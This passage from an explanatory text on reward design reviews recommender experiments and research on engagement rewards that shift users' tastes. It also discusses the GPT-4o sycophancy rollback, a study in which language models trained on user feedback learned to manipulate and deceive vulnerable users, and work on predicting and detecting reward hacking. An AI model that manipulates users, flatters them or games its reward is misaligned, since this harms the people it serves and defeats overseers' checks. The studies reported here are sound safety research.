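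The test of new shows gave much larger effects than the YouTube studies. Each user saw one banner for a podcast from a short list of Spotify's own exclusive shows. Among the 63% of users whom the choice of method could affect, the long-term method increased listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and the number of days with a listen by 32%. Fewer people tried the recommended show, as expected from a method that gives up some clicks for more lasting interest.

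The 81% covers only listening to the recommended show. A second test lasted nine weeks, covered tens of thousands of shows and measured total podcast listening. By the eighth week, the long-term method had increased this total by 1.7%. The number of users who made at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. These figures are a better guide to the overall benefit, but they don't measure whether the extra podcasts replaced music or whether users felt better off.

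Waiting for outcomes also slows efforts to improve the reward itself. To deal with this, Netflix engineers repeatedly propose a proxy for long-term satisfaction, train a policy on it, test the policy on users and revise the proxy. Maystre and colleagues describe a similar effort at a large video service, where researchers studied five candidate proxies, including the diversity of what people watched and how often they returned to the same content. Training on such proxies improved some longer-term outcomes.

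A cycle like this carries the same risk as backtest overfitting, because a useless proxy may pass one of many tests by luck. Repeating the successful test on new users would expose most of these flukes.

### Recommenders that generate items

*Generative recommenders*, such as OneRec from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, merge the separate stages into one model. The model represents each video as a short code and generates the code of the next recommendation piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. Reinforcement learning can then make the model more likely to recommend videos that a reward model scores highly.

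This design removes much of the hand-built processing between the stages, but its designers still have to choose the reward. Errors in the reward model may also matter more, because a generative model can search the whole catalogue for videos that the reward model overrates, while a ranking model can only reorder the few hundred candidates it receives. The generative model can also produce a code that matches no video, so the designers have to rule out or penalise invalid codes.

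### What company A/B tests can establish

Random assignment is a major strength of these studies because it rules out the possibility that the users who got the new recommender would have watched more anyway. Wu and colleagues report a 0.66% improvement, with an interval from 0.60% to 0.72%, so the change almost certainly caused a difference in what they measured.

It is less certain that reinforcement learning was responsible for the result. Spotify's control group used a system that predicted first listens, so the test compared two goals more than two training methods. Spotify's stickiness model makes ordinary statistical predictions, and Maystre and colleagues describe the result as a single step of policy improvement. A company could have built much the same system without setting out to use reinforcement learning.

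Outsiders can't check the measures. YouTube's main measure of satisfaction is internal, and a gain of 0.2% is hard to interpret without knowing the starting level or how a user would notice the difference. The companies also choose which tests to publish.

Short tests can also mislead. Chen and colleagues' tests ran for several days, and Wu and colleagues' for about a week or more. In Spotify's nine-week test, the benefits took many weeks to appear in full, so early results would have badly understated them. Harm, including any change in what users want, could build up just as slowly.

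A test on a small group also can't show what happens when everybody gets the new system. In Chen and colleagues' test, the new model learned almost entirely from the responses of users who still had the old one. After launch, a model learns from responses to its own recommendations, and video makers may start producing the kinds of videos it recommends most.

Finally, these results are averages. If 95% of users gained 1% in satisfaction and the other 5% lost 10%, the average would still rise by 0.45%.

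## Whether engagement rewards change users

A recommender can increase engagement by learning what a person likes or by changing the person's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy, and a click gets the same reward in both cases.

The argument that an engagement reward favours changing users has four steps:

1. What people see affects what they click on later and how often they come back.
2. Some tastes bring in more engagement than others, for example because a site has more content to match them or because they make people's choices easier to predict.
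3. If the reward covers a long enough period, a policy that moves people towards those tastes earns a higher return than one that leaves them alone.
4. Training favours policies with higher returns, so a capable algorithm will tend to find such a policy, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening videos and 20% of political ones, and each political video shown raises the click rate for political videos by one percentage point, up to 60%. A recommender that maximises only the chance of the next click will always show gardening. Over 100 videos, that gets 30 clicks, while showing only politics gets about 52. Showing only politics gets more clicks than showing only gardening over any period longer than 21 videos. A discount factor of 0.9 favours gardening, while one of 0.99 favours politics.

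The political videos start out as the worse choice and become worth showing only because they change the user's taste, which differs from showing people what they already click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use this difference to define *user tampering*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

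An ordinary click predictor can also change users' tastes. If the user's two starting percentages had been swapped, the predictor would have shown politics from the beginning, and the user's taste for politics would have grown. That change would be a side effect, though, because the predictor would have made the same choices if tastes were fixed.

### Why a short horizon may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding only the immediate response can fail to prevent a system from changing its users. They were concerned about a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away the people it finds hard to predict.

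They first tested the idea in a simple game in which an agent can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, and an ordinary policy-gradient agent did. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because the agent gives up reward now to improve its future situation.

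Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. When the population was large, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but the replacement step favoured agents whose past actions had left them better off.

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 sometimes failed without any such selection, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates right after cooperating, when either move earns more than it would after defecting, so it can overestimate the value of cooperating.

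A company could add the same kind of selection without noticing. If its engineers train rankers on immediate clicks but keep whichever version retains the most users after a month, they are also selecting for long-term effects on users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of user. Showing a user an article always increased that user type's interest in the article's topic, and user types that liked what they saw visited more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, with or without population-based training. With population-based training, its predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of user types also changed faster, and typically only one type was left after a few hundred steps.

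The researchers stress that they built the simulation so that some change in users was guaranteed. The experiment tests only whether the training method increases that change. Population-based training did so only when the network's accuracy was above 60%.

### Simulated users who can be polarised

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a recommender a more direct opportunity to change users. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. Of the five kinds of user, the strongly left-wing kind, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

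A Q-learning agent learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing the user's reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist's preferences alone because it had no way to change them in this simulation.

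Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks on that recommendation by 0.3. With 20 recommendations left, doing so still increases expected total clicks if it raises the later click rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, which explains the middle phase.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from research on social media, but they call their version greatly simplified. The simulated users also stay for all 30 recommendations, whereas a real person might close the app after a run of articles they dislike. Even in the simulation the gain was small, since a simple rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned a similar reward. The agent still learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers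 retrained it, so a small advantage can be enough for training to find such a policy.

### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, adapted a model from economics in which each user's taste is a point on a circle. Users gradually move towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy, while trying to keep enjoying what they like now. Users choose more predictably at two points on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

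The researchers trained recommenders with PPO, some to maximise immediate engagement and others to maximise engagement over a longer horizon. They then scored the chosen items by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. These last tastes are a rough stand-in for how people would have changed without a recommender. One version of the long-horizon recommender was also rewarded for the second and third scores, which in effect penalised it for changing people's tastes.

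| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by moving users to a part of the circle where its recommendations would have given them nothing before they moved. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

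The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that left it below the short-horizon recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company paid by advertisers might not accept it. The penalty also counts harmless changes against the recommender, such as a user coming to like jazz.

Real users' tastes cannot be observed directly, so the researchers also trained a network to infer tastes from past choices and predict how those tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained on this learned model did almost as well with the simulated users as one trained on the true model. To use the method on real people, designers would need a reasonable account of how tastes lead to choices, which is harder to get than it is for simulated users.

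Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that this won't happen in every real setting. The three simulations are therefore good evidence for the last two steps of the argument, that changing users can increase the system's reward and that training can find a way to do it. They don't support the first two steps, because the researchers assumed that recommendations change people in ways that raise engagement.

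### What people engage with and what they say they want

Most field studies examine systems that rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or staying on it for at least two minutes. Such rankers do not plan ahead, so these studies can show which posts an engagement objective selects, but not whether planning over a long horizon would make the selection worse.

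*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), and a positive number means the algorithm's selection scored higher on that measure.

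| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users barely preferred the posts it chose overall, and they liked the political posts it chose less than those in the chronological list. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what people said they wanted, at least in politics.

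Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings. The new lists were less angry and less partisan. Hostility fell mainly because the lists left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A reward based on surveys, like the one Google tested, could therefore make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. The result is tentative because there were only about 20 tweets per person to rank.

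A later audit of the same platform, now called X, suggests how the gap might arise. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from among these tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

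People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats on average replied to posts that went against theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had a weight of 27 and every other action had a weight of 1, replies would account for about two-thirds of the weighted total.

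Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, in which people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they argue again. They have not tested this experimentally. In such a loop, a person's feed could drift far from their values without the person changing.

### Whether feeds change opinions

To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have to assign the recommendations at random and measure people's opinions afterwards. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 8,883 people on a site the researchers built to resemble YouTube.

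In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch videos. After each video, they chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations. For half the participants, three of the four agreed with the video they had just seen, and for the other half, only two did. Participants could watch up to five videos and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

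The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives, compared with balanced recommendations. Opinions changed little. The few significant changes were small, such as a shift of 0.03 among conservatives in the third experiment, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The experiments could have detected shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. They found a larger shift among moderates, whose opinions depended on whether the researchers first showed them a liberal or a conservative video. Videos could therefore change opinions in this setting, but more slanted recommendations added little.

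The researchers set the slant of the recommendations themselves, and no system in these experiments learned from the participants. YouTube has used reinforcement learning in some of its recommenders, as described earlier, so that training may have influenced the pool of videos. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations kept moderates who started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In the first, they made moderates who started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes sooner. An agent rewarded for watch time could therefore learn to slant its recommendations for some people and not for others.

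Longer experiments have had mixed results. A 2023 study of the Facebook and Instagram feeds by Guess and colleagues measured effects between two weeks and three months after it began. Milli and colleagues report that the study found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards political opponents.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their chronological feeds. This is the strongest evidence here that a feed can change what people think and whom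 they choose to follow. The study does not show that the change made people easier to engage, or that the algorithm promoted those posts because they made people easier to engage.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot trained on users' ratings has a similar incentive, because its replies can influence the same people who supply the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days.

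OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, a small live test suggested that people liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's explanation did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode also shows a model adapting to what users approve of, which is different from changing the users.

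In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Manipulation that targets only vulnerable users is hard to find by sampling conversations. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of missing them all. An average rating wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the people being manipulated give good ratings.

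As with the simulated news readers, the researchers set how vulnerable the users were. Their experiment shows that a chatbot can learn in training to find and exploit people who are already vulnerable, but not that it makes people more vulnerable over time.

### Small effects and slow changes

Sceptics can reply that the measured effects are mostly small or brief. Liu and colleagues argue that their null results contradict popular claims that YouTube radicalises large numbers of people. They also defend the length of their test, which exposed people to videos for 23 minutes, compared with a median of 101 seconds in similar persuasion experiments, many of which found clear effects.

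However, a short experiment can miss a change that builds up slowly. Suppose one evening of slanted videos moves a person's opinion by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' scale. That is a twentieth of the smallest shift they could detect, and detecting it would take about 400 times as many participants, or roughly a million people per experiment. If the effects added up, 100 such evenings would move the person by 0.1, more than any effect of slanted recommendations in their study.

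The effects might also fade. If half of each evening's effect wore off before the next, the total would never exceed 0.002. A single session can't show whether effects accumulate or fade, so the null results neither rule out a large long-term effect nor provide evidence of one. The Facebook and Instagram study is some evidence against a rapid build-up of political hostility on those sites. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could miss effects on small groups of especially susceptible people.

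Even a long experiment can miss changes in what people post, just as the company A/B tests can. Milli and colleagues point out that such changes would also appear in chronological feeds, so their comparison could not capture them.

Most of these studies also measured political opinions, but the argument about engagement rewards concerns any taste or habit that makes a person easier to engage. Someone could come to prefer shorter videos, or check an app more often, without changing their political views. A direct test, which none of these field studies ran, would randomly assign people to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender for several months, then give both groups the same recommendations and compare what they chose.

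## Testing a reward before, during and after training

Designers can find many faults in a reward before training by writing down a few possible episodes and adding up the reward for each. This is faster and cheaper than running a recommender on real users for months to discover them.

### Scoring trajectories by hand

A *trajectory* is the record of one episode's states, actions and rewards. To test a reward, designers need at least three: one in which the agent does the task well, one in which it does something clearly bad, and one in which it does nothing. If ranking the three by return gives a different order from the one people would choose, the reward is wrong, whichever training algorithm is used.

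In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested reward functions from published research by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner of the grid, water is in another, and walls block some of the routes. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and it is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

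One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The table below applies that reward to three trajectories. To keep the sums simple, the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns exactly ten steps after a drink. In the experiment, thirst returned at random.

| Trajectory | Steps fed | Steps hungry, not thirsty | Steps hungry and thirsty | Participant's reward | Reward of 1 per step fed |
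|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks back and forth between water and food | 10 | 100 | 90 | −50 | 10 |
| Stays at the water and drinks | 0 | 200 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Stands still, thirsty throughout | 0 | 0 | 200 | −200 | 0 |

The agent that drinks and never eats gets the highest return, and Booth and colleagues report that drinking forever is the best policy under this reward. Removing the 0.3 would not fix the problem, because drinking would then score 0, while the penalty for being hungry and thirsty would bring the score for walking to the food down to −80. Rewarding only the steps on which the agent is fed ranks the trajectories correctly.

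When the food is only three steps from the water, the participant's reward gives about 75 for walking back and forth and 60 for drinking, so a designer who checked only that layout would find nothing wrong. In the study, 83% of participants chose a reward that worked with the food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% chose one that also worked with them in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to participants forgetting that the agent adds up rewards over the whole episode. Most participants set each reward according to how good they thought the situation was, and only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

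The weakness of trajectory checks is that somebody has to think of the bad trajectory. Designers who had never imagined a boat circling in a lagoon would not have scored one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose a bad reward and shows them to the designer. In tests with a simulated designer, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one of the revealing environments, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

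### How much risk a reward makes worthwhile

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still make reckless driving worthwhile. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 100 for a crash. A successful trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores −50, and staying parked scores 0, so the order is right. To see how much risk the reward allows, find the chance of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

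$$100\,p - 50\,(1-p) = 0$$

Driving earns more reward than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost two trips in three, or about once every 10 kilometres. If the designers will accept only one crash per million kilometres, they have to set the penalty at 10 million points.

Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine driving rewards and found that none required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car could have crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver and still been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

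The usual objection to a huge penalty is that the agent will learn early in training not to drive at all, like the market makers that stopped trading. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

The same calculation works for other tasks. Suppose a browsing agent earns 1 for buying the right product, loses 1 for buying the wrong one, and gets 0 for stopping to ask the user. It should then buy whenever it is more than 50% sure. If users want it to be 95% sure before buying, the penalty for a wrong purchase has to be 19.

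Knox and colleagues list six further checks. The first two can show that a reward is faulty, while the other four give only warnings:

- **Unsafe shaping.** Of 19 driving papers, 13 rewarded habits as well as outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.
- **Loopholes.** When a trained agent does something unwanted, the designers can edit the trajectory just enough to remove that behaviour and score both versions. If the unwanted version scores higher, there is probably a loophole in the reward.
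- **Missing outcomes.** A reward for progress that leaves out passengers' comfort gives the car no reason to avoid violent braking.
- **Double counting.** A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both charge for the same dented bumper.
- **Tuning by trial and error.** A reward that designers adjusted until the agent performed well may work only in the conditions they tried.
- **An incomplete description.** Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely fully stated its reward, its discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode.

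### What trial and error does to a reward

In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. Since they usually do this with one algorithm and one set of training parameters, they may end up with a reward that works well only with that setup.

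Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the food-and-water task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents were fed during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between two rankings, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Knowing which rewards worked best with one setting therefore barely helped in choosing a reward for another.

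Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test with 107 rewards that the participants had written. With one of these rewards, agents trained with DDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, were fed for an average of about 139,000 steps over all of training, compared with about 15,000 for agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method.

The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is generous, because a designer who uses only one algorithm needs a reward that works only with that one, and all the experiments use a single toy task. But designers do change algorithms, and Knox and colleagues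 suspect that they usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning. Training with a second algorithm and a different discount factor is therefore a worthwhile check before relying on the final reward.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can use it to tune a shaping reward if they keep that reward separate from the true reward, and they can change the true reward if watching the agent has taught them something about what they want.

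### Learned and model-written rewards

Designers who can't write down what they want may still recognise it when they see it. They can show people pairs of trajectories or answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the model's scores. A difference of 2 points means that about 88% of people should prefer $A$. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Many different reward models can fit the same choices equally well, however, and they may disagree about behaviour that nobody compared.

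*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of reward for language models, which appear in the middle rows of this table. The other two rows are judgements based on the cases described so far.

| Source of the reward | Main advantage | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Formula written by hand | Designers can read it and score trajectories with it | Leaves out an outcome or gives it the wrong weight |
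| Model trained on human comparisons | Covers qualities that are hard to define | Gives high scores to superficial traits, such as an authoritative tone |
| AI judge | Costs less than human ratings | Has the judge's own biases and blind spots |
| Program that checks the result | Gives objective verdicts | Ignores how the agent reached the result |
| Code written by a language model | Saves designers time, and they can still read it | May suit only the training runs used to select it |

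Designers can test reward code written by a language model on trajectories, as they would any other reward formula. They can test a learned reward model the same way, but they can't read it to find out why a bad trajectory scored well.

Systems that write reward code typically have a language model propose several rewards, train an agent on each, and ask the model to improve the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites RF-Agent, which searches through a tree of candidates, and REvolve, which uses human feedback to evolve them. This is still trial and error, only much faster, so the risk of overfitting is at least as great. Booth and colleagues point out that automated methods usually choose a reward before tuning the rest of the training, and they suggest searching for both together.

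A different approach keeps the hand-written reward but doesn't take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. If they wrote it for a robot that crosses grass and gravel, it isn't reliable evidence of what they would want on ice. The method infers which true objectives could have led them to write that reward, then plans cautiously wherever those objectives conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking. However, the agent may avoid ice even when crossing it would have been fine.

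*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking any of these rewards by measuring how closely the reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. The measure could mislead designers if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

### Rewards that fail only for stronger agents

A reward can also pass a test because the agent was too weak to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with faulty rewards, or proxies, and varied the agents' abilities by changing network size, training length, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour, and with four, behaviour changed abruptly as agents became more capable.

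In one environment, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journey times for everyone, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, because merging would slow the cars already on the motorway, which outnumber those waiting to join.

In an invented example, 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second while the agent waits to merge. If it keeps waiting, the average speed of all 21 cars is 28.6 metres per second. If it merges and everyone slows to 28, the average is 28. Waiting therefore gives the agent a higher reward, even though it never finishes its journey.

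Designers often test a reward on a small agent first. This is risky because behaviour can change abruptly as agents get larger, so results from small agents may show no sign of what a larger one will do. Pan and colleagues knowingly chose faulty proxies, so their figure of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how many ordinary rewards would fail in this way.

### Watching a second measure and stopping early

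A faulty reward can keep rising as behaviour gets worse, so designers need a second measure during training that the agent is not rewarded for. For a trading agent, this could be the largest drawdown on data kept out of training. For a recommender, it could be answers to a survey not used in the reward, and for a browsing agent, it could be the human checks on accepted attempts described earlier.

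Designers should also watch some episodes, including those with the highest return, where an exploit is most likely to appear. Saving copies of the policy during training lets them return to the last copy made before the second measure started to fall. But if they use the same measure to choose among many policies, they can overfit to it, as with backtests.

Often there is no good second measure. Karwowski and colleagues, whose account of Goodhart's law appeared earlier, derived a stopping rule that needs only the proxy and an estimate of how wrong it could be. They express that error as an angle $\theta$ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. If $\eta_i$ stands for the discounted visit counts of policy $\pi_i$, training should stop when

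$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the largest possible gain per unit in any direction, counting only the part of the reward that policies can affect. If the designers believe the angle is at most 20°, they should stop when the gain falls below 34% of that maximum. The policy is then moving at more than 70° to the proxy's direction, so a true reward 20° from the proxy could be more than 90° from the direction of movement, and would then be falling.

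The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every one of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, though fewer than a fifth of them had shown such a fall without it. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

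If the designers underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. The environments also had at most a few hundred states. In a large environment, estimating the visit counts takes a lot of computation, and nobody has yet shown that the rule works for a game like Dota 2 or for a recommender.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who already have a policy they trust can penalise the agent for moving too far from it. PPO's clipping does not do this, because many small updates can still add up to a large change.

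*Correlated Proxies* starts from the idea that a proxy may be reliable for the kind of behaviour that the trusted policy produces and unreliable elsewhere. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the proxy there. Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

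Here $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average proxy reward per step, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of time that the new and trusted policies spend on each action in each state. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) term measures how much these shares differ, and grows very large if the new policy often does something that the trusted one hardly ever did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* explains that the penalty is heavier when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward.

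Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 10, so that $\lambda$ is 6, and the trusted boat-racing policy spends 1% of its time circling in the lagoon. A policy that circles 2% of the time but otherwise behaves the same loses 0.6 points per step. One that circles half the time loses about 30 points per step, so circling that often would have to earn a lot of reward to be worthwhile.

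The formula gives a lower limit on improvement, so if the new policy scores higher than the trusted one, its true reward is higher too. This holds because part of the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, and a policy can inflate that part only by behaving differently from the trusted one. The penalty is at least as large as the most it could gain that way.

In tests on several of Pan and colleagues' environments, agents trained with this penalty earned more true reward in every case. The more common penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. *Correlated Proxies* found that, in some environments, it was hard to tune to prevent reward hacking while still allowing much improvement. A likely reason is that small changes in probability at every step can add up to a very different trajectory.

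Using the penalty requires an extra network during training to estimate the difference between the policies, as well as at least some measurements of the true reward to estimate the correlation. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the trusted policy never tried.

### Predicting and detecting reward hacking

Recent research on predicting and detecting reward hacking mostly concerns language models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run, when hacking will take over. They define this as the first step at which at least half of the agent's attempts are hacks. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained either of two known loopholes.

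For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, without modelling the network itself. It learns from earlier training runs how each batch of attempts changes these probabilities. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the small model and then predicted eight new set-ups for the larger one. The typical error in predicting when hacking would start was 11.3%. Running each new set-up five times and using those results as the prediction gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs differ so much. The simulator also ranked the set-ups by risk fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85.

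A higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean that hacking took over sooner. Presenting easy problems before hard ones and making more attempts at each problem both made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, and found training plans that ran for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. This delays hacking but does not remove the loophole, and it works only for loopholes that can already be detected automatically. The new set-ups also used the same problems as the earlier runs, so designers with a new task would have to do reference runs first.

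Detecting reward hacks after they happen can cost very little. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on a laptop to recognise hacks in records of agents working at a computer terminal. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts, the network caught 83% of the hacks, compared with 71% for a large language model acting as a judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the network costs roughly 10,000 times less per attempt than the judge.

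Even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms if hacking is rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are hacks, the detector flags about 8 of them along with about 50 attempts that are not hacks, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The detector may be good enough for choosing which episodes a person should watch, but it would work poorly as an automatic penalty.

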